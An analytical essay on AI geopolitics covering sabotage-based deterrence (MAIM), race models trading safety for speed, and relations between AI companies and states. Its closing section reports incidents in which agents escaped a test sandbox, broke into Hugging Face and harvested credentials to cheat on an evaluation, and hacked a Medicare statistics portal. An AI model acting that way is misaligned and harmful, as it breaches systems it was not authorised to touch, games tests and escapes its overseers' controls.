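Sabotage rarely destroys a capability permanently. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that developers track training closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged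 each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he has yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even military strikes, stopped AI development altogether. A few games are weak evidence, but they fit the calculation above, in which the builder can tolerate a moderate chance of sabotage.

The value of a delay depends on how far behind the saboteur is. If China is seven months behind the United States and sabotage delays the Americans by six months, the gap nearly closes. A country that is ten years behind would still be nine and a half years behind after the same delay.

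A country in the second position would have to keep attacking. Suppose each operation gains six months and carries a 10 per cent risk of starting a war. Ten operations would gain five years, but the chance of getting through all of them without a war would be only 35 per cent. A cabinet that approved the operations one at a time might find the risk of each acceptable.

### Red lines and time to act

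Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. They must credibly have both the ability and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must be responsive to such harms and gains. He thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem.

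Defenders of deterrence by sabotage usually give the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. The distinction is clear in principle, but research can become much faster while people still do some of the work. For example, it would speed up if AI did a share of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed.

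| Share of research done by AI | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In theory, a laboratory that had automated 90 per cent of its research would do ten years of work in one without crossing a red line drawn at full autonomy. Real gains would be smaller, because AI also takes time to work and experiments need chips. Still, the laboratory could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Red lines based on what a model can do have the same problem. According to MIRI's essay, developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities and often find ways to improve a model after training it.

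Critics and defenders disagree most sharply about how much time a rival would have to act. Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Neither claim rests on much evidence, because nobody has observed a full recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if waiting until a recursion proved too late, governments could agree on earlier red lines and monitor them through inspections.

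Abecassis considers this plan circular because governments need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but are supposed to obtain those inspections by making the threat. They could try to avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to a dangerous project, but that would be closer to blackmail than to self-defence. He suggests moving the red line back to things outsiders can see, such as chip factories or very large concentrations of compute.

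Defenders also answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. IAPS makes the same argument about Russian pilots, who don't know precisely what would make a NATO country shoot them down and are more careful as a result. Mueller notes that a precise red line can even backfire, because a rival then knows how far it can safely go.

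Both governments would know if a power cut hit half a country or a jet entered foreign airspace. When AI research becomes slightly more automated from one month to the next, there is no distinct event for them to recognize. Uncertainty about how a state would respond can strengthen deterrence, but uncertainty about whether anything has happened is much less useful.

### Can rivals see what they are meant to stop?

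*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI work. It might see the rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a harmless project. Or it might miss a new method that needs few chips and fail to act. For example, counting chips would have given little warning of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them.

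Arnold lists further difficulties. Progress may come in spurts, faster than spies can report it. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites. A spy who can see how far a project has come may also be able to steal it, so the target has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Each side might also understate its progress to avoid sabotage.

The saboteur's inequality can be used to estimate how sure a laggard would need to be that a project is a real bid for superintelligence before sabotaging it. If the loss of 0.6 in the first row of the table occurs only when the project is a real bid, covert sabotage is worthwhile once the laggard thinks the chance of that is above 56 per cent. The threshold falls to 14 per cent if the laggard expects retaliation one time in twenty instead of one time in five. At that level of suspicion, six out of seven attacks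 would hit projects that were not bids. Methods that are easy to deny reduce the chance of retaliation, so they make the threat of sabotage more credible but also make mistaken attacks more common.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that critics wrongly blame MAIM for it. They are right that the fear and guesswork would exist anyway, but a policy of sabotage also prepares governments to act on their guesses. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity. Without its inspections and talks, MAIM is only a policy of sabotage, so whether it improves on an unmanaged race depends on whether they happen.

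### When the research is automated inside a developer

Automated research would probably make the visibility problem worse. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. If OpenAI divided its compute evenly between research and serving users at the end of 2025, it had close to 0.9 million H100-equivalents serving users. It could move many of those to research without building new data centres.

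The MAIM proposal also lists scientists' professional activities among the things spies could watch, since researchers change employers, attend conferences and sometimes reveal more than they should. If AI systems did most of the work, spies would have less of this activity to watch. Fewer employees would need to know about the most important results, so a foreign agency would also have fewer people to recruit.

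Automated research would give rivals some new clues. It creates records of every experiment, and a spy who got into them might learn more than from a dozen human sources. A company that stopped hiring researchers, or slowed its product releases while its power use kept growing, would also attract attention. But a company that was short of money or serving more customers could show the same signs.

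The developer's own government might not know either. A president could honestly tell a rival that no recursion was under way and be wrong. The rival would have to judge whether the president was well informed as well as honest.

### Credibility and escalation

A state that threatens sabotage has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that other threats could deter MAIM attacks. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination through AI to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could encourage this view by committing in advance to massive retaliation and protecting its data centres.

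Wildeford and Delaney also list the conditions that made MAD work and find most of them missing from MAIM. A nuclear launch is visible, its origin is usually clear, and a submarine's missiles would very probably inflict the threatened damage. An attack on an AI project might fail, and the project's owner might rebuild or move the work elsewhere. Governments regard AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. For MAIM to work, they would have to see a large training run as close to an act of war.

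Hendrycks and Khoja think these norms can change, as they did for nuclear weapons, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require attribution, because a builder that expects unexplained failures has less reason to start, even if it can't identify the saboteur.

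Their last point is correct for denial, but it creates a problem for the escalation ladder. If an early attack is meant to warn the builder that it has gone too far, the builder needs to know who attacked and why. An unexplained failure might be a warning from China or an ordinary engineering fault.

Mueller expects large attacks to be easier to deter than small ones. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take a large attack, which the American nuclear arsenal makes very dangerous. Subtle or limited attacks below some threshold would be unlikely to bring a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. So the forms of sabotage a government could most believably threaten are also those least likely to stop a determined builder. This seems to be MAIM's most serious weakness, and it suggests a future like the one in Abecassis's exercises, with a lot of sabotage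 but little deterrence.

Better security would make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This is why supporters of MAIM are wary of strong protection. But weak security also helps thieves, and a builder has obvious reasons not to accept that.

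The two sides also disagree about where to put data centres. The MAIM proposal favours remote places, where an attack would kill few people and be less likely to lead to war. Those lower risks also make the data centres more tempting targets. Mueller mentions the opposite option of placing assets near civilians, which makes escalation more likely and may therefore discourage an attack.

### What concentration exposes

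Concentration makes sabotage easier because a few sites hold so much of the compute. Suppose a project depends on one site and an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of disabling it. If the developer spreads the work over ten sites and can carry on with any three, the attacker must disable at least eight. If the attacker has the same chance at each site and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping the project falls to 38 per cent. However, large training runs are easier to manage in one place.

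The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. A single training run may use one or two sites, but Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and argues that neither could hit all of those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. At the end of 2025, about 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five leading developers, many of them in the United States, and the government could order some of that capacity into a national effort. A saboteur might therefore stop one company's project fairly easily but have great difficulty stopping a national one.

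Unequal holdings also affect retaliation in kind. If the United States and China each destroyed half of the other's AI compute, the American lead would stay at about 7 to 1, although the United States would lose far more compute. If each destroyed the same number of chips, equal to half of China's stock, the lead would grow to about 13 to 1. Chip-for-chip retaliation therefore favors the leader. The laggard does better with methods that disable a large share of the leader's chips at once, and the concentration of those chips makes such methods easier to find.

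The Iranian strikes of March 2026 showed how exposed ordinary data centres are. According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before. Amazon said that drones directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes significant disruption to banking, business and consumer services in the region.

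Commercial data centres have no air defences of their own, and The Conversation (2026) suggests that Iran may have struck the ones it did because it could. On 31 March Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026). A country with no frontier AI and no nuclear weapons was able to threaten the firms that hold most of the world's compute. But Iran was already at war and the sites were close by, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether a country at peace would attack a data centre in Tennessee.

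### Nuclear powers without frontier AI

Most discussions of MAIM consider only the United States and China, but IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. China could be what Mueller calls a "fast follower", letting the Americans do the expensive work and then copying it. Sabotage would slow the research it hoped to copy. Stolen models would be less useful to Russia, which has few chips to run them on.

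Sabotaging Russian data centres in return would hardly trouble Russia either. The United States would have to threaten something else, and Russia's nuclear arsenal limits which threats would be safe to make. Russia would be trying to protect that same arsenal, because its claim to be a great power depends on nuclear weapons far more than China's does.

Delay alone doesn't help Russia much. Unless it can use the extra months to obtain AI of its own or join an agreement, it has to keep attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that states with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the results. They think MAIM's transparency measures would make this less likely, but Russia would need to be included for that to work. A private understanding between the United States and China to develop superintelligence slowly and watch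 each other closely could reassure both of them but leave Russia as frightened as before.

Allies might object too, since a loss of control would threaten them as well, though they would have other ways to complain.

Retaliation also becomes less predictable when a third country could carry out sabotage. A victim with only one plausible suspect can guess who attacked it even without proof. If there are two suspects, a careful government may do nothing, so both have less reason to fear retaliation. A less careful government may retaliate against the wrong country, and the United States and China could then go to war over sabotage by Russia.

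## Is an AI race safer with fewer competitors?

Developers racing to build powerful AI can cause a disaster without attacking anyone. If careful testing takes time, a developer afraid of losing may skip some of it and release a system it can't control. More competitors would seem to increase this risk, because each has more rivals to fear. In most formal models of such races they do, but there are exceptions, and how far ahead the leader is can matter more than the number of competitors.

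### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

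A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose team A has a skill of 1.5 and team B has 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1, so each team gets nothing if the other wins. If A takes every precaution, it scores 0.5 (its skill minus its safety level of 1). B can beat that with any safety level below 0.6, which gives it an almost 60 per cent chance of a working AI instead of nothing. A therefore has to lower its safety level, and B responds by lowering its own, until A's reaches 0.4. B could then match A's score only by giving up all precautions, and it would gain nothing because disaster would be certain. A still wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

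In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent, and with a lead of 1 it would be zero. If enmity were 0.5, a lead of 0.4 would reduce the chance to 20 per cent.

A third team with a skill of 0.8 would not change these figures, because A only has to worry about B. Shutting down the weakest competitor would therefore not make this race safer, but merging A and B would.

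### More teams, more enmity and more information

The number of teams matters when nobody yet knows how skilled the teams are. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1. A high *µ* means skill counts for much more than risk-taking.

| Maximum skill (*µ*) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
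| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In the column where nobody knows any team's skill, teams don't know their own either. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, which happens one time in two with two teams and one time in five with five, so adding teams lowers the risk a team takes by being careless.

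When every team's skill is known, extra teams are dangerous because they are likely to narrow the gap in skill between the top two. That gap averages a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five.

The bottom two rows are the exception. When each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only unskilled teams take risks in this case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

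Nowhere in the model is the race safer when teams have information about skill than when they have none. Knowing rivals' skill as well as their own usually increases the danger when enmity is high, because a team that sees a close rival has to cut its precautions. When enmity is low, it can reduce the danger. For example, with two teams and both *µ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own skill and 67 per cent if each knows both.

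Lower enmity always reduces the risk, sometimes by about as much as a large cut in the number of teams. With five teams, *µ* at 2 and everyone's skill known, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 67 to 45 per cent. Removing three of the five teams instead would lower it to 42 per cent.

A lone developer in this model would have no reason to take any risk. That conclusion is too optimistic, because the model assumes that teams know how to make AI completely safe and only have to decide whether to take the time. A real monopolist might not know how, or might think its system was safe when it wasn't.

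### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and their chances of winning follow the difference form of the contest success function, so a small lead helps but doesn't guarantee victory. How much it helps depends on a parameter, *m*, called decisiveness.

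Suppose two equally skilled states with an enmity of 1 both take every precaution. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to only 55 per cent when *m* is 1, and its expected payoff falls to 0.44. When *m* is 10, its chance rises to 88 per cent and its payoff to 0.70, so the other state has to respond. If both know that they are equally skilled, they still take every precaution for any *m* up to 2, but the risk of disaster is 50 per cent when *m* is 4 and 80 per cent when it is 10.

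Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology extends an existing one, and low when success depends on finding a new idea. If developers can reach superintelligence just by scaling up today's methods, the race is therefore likely to be decisive, and more dangerous than one in which they need a scientific breakthrough.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a state with a small lead is nearly certain to win. Otherwise, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than only their own. The earlier warning about information therefore applies only to highly decisive races.

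The Manhattan Project shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can also drive a race. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations. The Americans continued partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

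A large lead doesn't always make a race safer either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A bitter rival that is far behind may see a gamble as its only chance. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the international nuclear agency, the leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

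A wide lead in AI could make a race between the United States and its allies safer but a race between the United States and China more dangerous.

### Two governments that could both slow down

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) replaces the choice of a safety level with a simpler choice between two speeds. Two identical countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate and pay less attention to risk. One country is certain to get there first and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, whoever is first.

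Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if *c* is 1 | Payoffs if *c* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a shared cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, accelerating is worthwhile only if the other country does it too. This is a coordination problem, and both countries can go slowly if each trusts the other to do the same. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem when the shared cost *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example.

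Even in the second case, a country should go slowly only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Abraham and colleagues model only two countries, but if a country faced four rivals with the same payoffs, all four would have to hold back. If their decisions were independent, the country would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of each one. Having fewer competitors would therefore make restraint easier here, even with unchanged incentives.

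In this model, accelerating is always the best reply to acceleration because a second accelerating country adds no further damage. If it added more than 2 to the damage in the example, it would do better to hold back even after its rival had accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if the danger depended on how many countries accelerated.

They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems distant, because the ordinary profits of AI then count for more than the final prize. In the dilemma above, suppose each country sticks to one speed throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, going slowly must earn a country only 0.11 a year more than accelerating alone would for cooperation to hold. At 50 per cent, it must earn 1 a year more. Going slowly may not earn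 more, since customers tend to pay for the best model. Threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side breaks the agreement can help, but only if each side can detect a breach.

Root is more pessimistic about the United States and China. In the first of his games, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. The competition gets worse when he adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when shared risks grow. All the games have two players, so they can't show what effect a third would have, but the results with wonder weapons suggest that a lead is more destabilising when it brings military power.

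### When a bigger disaster doesn't slow the race

Shared danger encourages restraint in both RAND papers, but not in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan considers a later stage, when either side could deploy AGI and each expects the other to do so soon.

Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of working safely, the prize is worth 100, and deploying it costs 10. If it fails, each side loses 200. The side that deploys first expects 60 from the prize, minus 80 for the risk of disaster and 10 for the cost, which totals −30. The other side gets no share of the prize but runs the same risk, so it expects −80. Each side would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

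If the disaster were ten times worse, the first side would expect −750 and the second −800. Being first would still be worth 50 more than being second, because both sides lose the same amount in a disaster. The range of cases in which a state deploys despite expecting a loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", therefore grows as the potential disaster gets worse. For the same reason, he expects a small AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

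The prospect of a worse disaster can even speed up the race if each side believes it is more careful than its rival. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's has 50 per cent, it expects to prevent a tenth of the potential loss by going first. That reduction is 20 when the potential loss is 200, and 200 when it is 2,000.

Tan argues that the cancellation would hold for any number of players, since all of them would suffer the disaster. But the cancellation depends on comparing "I deploy" with "my rival deploys", and leaves out the possibility that nobody does. Suppose a state that waits isn't sure its rival will deploy, and that everyone gets 0 if nobody does. The size of the disaster then matters a great deal. Waiting is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below 37.5 per cent with the smaller disaster, or below 94 per cent with the larger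 one.

The number of rivals also matters. If there were four instead of one, and each decided independently, a state facing the smaller disaster should wait only if each rival's chance of deploying was below 11 per cent. Tan's bleak result is therefore most convincing near the end of a race with several capable competitors, and least convincing while one side knows it is well ahead. He accepts that a leader can safely wait if it can verify that its rival is far from success. Near the end of the race, however, the same monitoring might panic the side that is behind into deploying an unsafe system before it loses for good.

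### If the winner doesn't take everything

Much of the danger in these models comes from the gap between winning and losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is 0 when a rival's success is as good as one's own, and nobody then cuts corners on safety. In Abraham and colleagues' example, raising the payoff for finishing second from 2 to 7 lowers the gain from accelerating alone from 2 to 0.75. The gain is then less than the smaller shared cost of 1, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. In Tan's example, being first brings no advantage once the other side receives about 42 per cent of the prize.

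*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to expect a smaller gap. AI may improve through many levels, with no single step that gives its owner control over everyone else. To gain that control, a country might need to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Such a lead would be hard to build because advancing the frontier seems harder than catching up, and hard to keep because rivals could steal models or sabotage projects. If AI improved itself fast enough to create a huge lead anyway, the leader might lose control of it, in which case no country would have won.

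Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case in a series of payoff tables, which they combine here with invented numbers. The numbers show only how a state would rank the outcomes.

| Assumption added | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Races are more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
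| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma because the added danger makes a race worse without making it less tempting to race alone. That temptation disappears only when winning brings a smaller payoff. In the last row, each side does best if neither races, but would still race if it expected the other to.

The final step is the weakest, since anyone who doubts that the United States and China can cooperate will also doubt that cooperation is worth 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that announcing a race makes one more likely. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race had begun, citing low government investment and the free release of many leading models.

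### Would a faster race be over sooner?

In "Racing Toward Clarity", her contribution to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable, since it may shorten the dangerous period.

Shortening the transition to AGI works best for dangers that build up with time, such as the risk that a false alarm or a crisis leads to war. If the risk of war is 2 per cent each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent over ten years but only 8 per cent over four. However, a faster transition may also be more frightening. If it raised the yearly risk to 5 per cent, a four-year transition would be about as dangerous as a ten-year transition at 2 per cent.

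Other dangers come from taking a particular step, such as switching on the first system that could escape human control. Taking that step sooner doesn't make it safer, and may leave less time to prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Lawmaking, treaty negotiations and public debate don't speed up to match.

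Supporters of racing reply that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them, and that those systems could do some of the research. These are reasons to reach a given level of capability early, but not to move past it quickly. A developer that reached it first could stop and study its system for as long as its lead lasted. The seven-month average lag of Chinese models might allow several months of extra testing. But an American company that used that time for testing would also have to worry about other American companies, whose models are probably closer to its own.

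## What changes when firms hold the capability and most states do not?

Deterrence theory usually treats each rival as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker that owns its weapons, chooses when to use them and keeps or breaks its own promises. Frontier AI divides these roles between companies, which build and run the systems, and governments, which command the forces that could respond to an attack on those systems. Most other states have neither frontier AI nor the chips to build it.

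### What companies can't do

If a rival state bombs a company's data centre, the company cannot retaliate militarily. It can withdraw its services from the attacker's country, but that does little harm to a state that already does without them. Serious punishment has to come from the company's government, which must decide whether a private loss is worth a war. In the earlier sabotage example, a laggard expected to gain 0.30 from a missile strike and lose 0.40 to retaliation, which it thought was 80 per cent likely. If it thought Washington was only 50 per cent likely to retaliate for an attack on a private building, perhaps one on foreign soil, the expected loss would fall to 0.25 and the strike would be worthwhile.

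A company's chips, staff and bank accounts are also within its government's reach. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was independent enough to quarrel with the military, but American forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it.

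Companies also compete within one country. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, counts two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close and hostile competitor makes the leader cut its precautions, and that competitor may be in the same country. If an American company leads its nearest Chinese rival by 0.4 and another American company by 0.1, and the enmity between all three is 1, the domestic rival raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 per cent. The domestic rival adds to the risk unless the enmity between the two American companies is 0.25 or less.

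Another difficulty is that a state's intentions can change after it makes a promise. Patell and Guest (2026) raise this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which studies how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, a rival holds off from a preventive attack only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the cost of attacking divided by the loss it fears. If attacking costs 0.1 and the feared loss is 0.6, that limit is one in six.

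A company might break its promise, or its government might take over the system and ignore what the company said. If a rival sees a 10 per cent chance of each, and the two are independent, the chance that the promise fails is 19 per cent. A rival that would tolerate a 10 per cent risk but not a 19 per cent risk would therefore accept either risk alone but attack when it faces both.

A president's promise binds companies only if the law requires them to keep it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on powerful new models. According to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's essay, it asks some companies to let the government review such models 30 days before public release. A company could comply fully and still run a more dangerous unreleased model internally.

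### Companies as powers in their own right

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) discusses Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's claim that a "technopolar" order is emerging, in which technology companies hold the kind of power once reserved for states. Spending figures give this some support. Segal reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly a thirtieth of American private investment in AI in 2024. He also warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or content rules.

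Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release because of its hacking abilities, and at first gave access only to the American and British governments and about 50 American companies. Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a news summary by an Australian member of parliament, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, including the Australian government. Australia thus received a tool important to its national security because a foreign company chose to offer it.

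This is power over customers, but it's much weaker against the company's own government. The technopolar claim would be more convincing if a developer obtained superintelligence before any government could control it. Segal thinks such a company could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons.

### Do rivals see companies as arms of the state?

A rival government may not care who legally owns a system if it believes the state can use it. The best evidence on this comes from Xiao's 2025 dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, which draws on more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao examined what happened after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. To separate AlphaGo's effect from existing trends, Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines comparable cases to estimate what would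 have happened without the event.

Chinese military writers published significantly more about AI after AlphaGo than this estimate predicted. Xiao calls this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The texts also treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American AI power. This overstated what the US government controlled, since DeepMind was based in London and its program played a board game. Military researchers also have an incentive to describe foreign technology as a threat, because it helps them get funding. Their articles show how part of the Chinese military thinks, but China's leaders may judge a crisis differently.

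American policy has since given foreign analysts more evidence of links between AI companies and the state. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. That is little more than 1 per cent of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay for computing power in 2026, so the awards hardly make the companies dependent on the military. But they are public, and analysts looking for such links will find them. Patell and Guest say that rivals might believe the ties are close even where they are limited.

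Americans see Chinese companies in much the same way. *Dark Path* (2026), a study of Chinese investment in El Salvador, notes that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the authorities. It also cites public advisories in which some of these companies are suspected of supporting hackers with the government's tacit approval. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes AGI as a top priority in China's increasingly centralised technology planning. Defense One (2025) reports enthusiasm in China for the military potential of DeepSeek's models.

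The suspicion is better founded in China's case, because Chinese companies have a broader legal duty to cooperate and could hardly quarrel publicly with the army as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. But this difference may not reassure Beijing, which could take the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic as proof either that American companies are independent or that the government punishes those that try to be.

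### When a company's agents break in

Two incidents in 2026 partly tested these perceptions. In both, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered someone else's computers without authorisation.

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tried to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way out through its own research network. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began searching elsewhere for answers. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

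On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had harvested credentials and spread through the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, and it had informed the police. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had done it. That same day, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, still described the incident as a cyberattack.

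The other break-in happened earlier but took longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.

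| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, on finding OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns who did it | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI sent its warning about the portal to an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. The agent had read parts of program files, listed others and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

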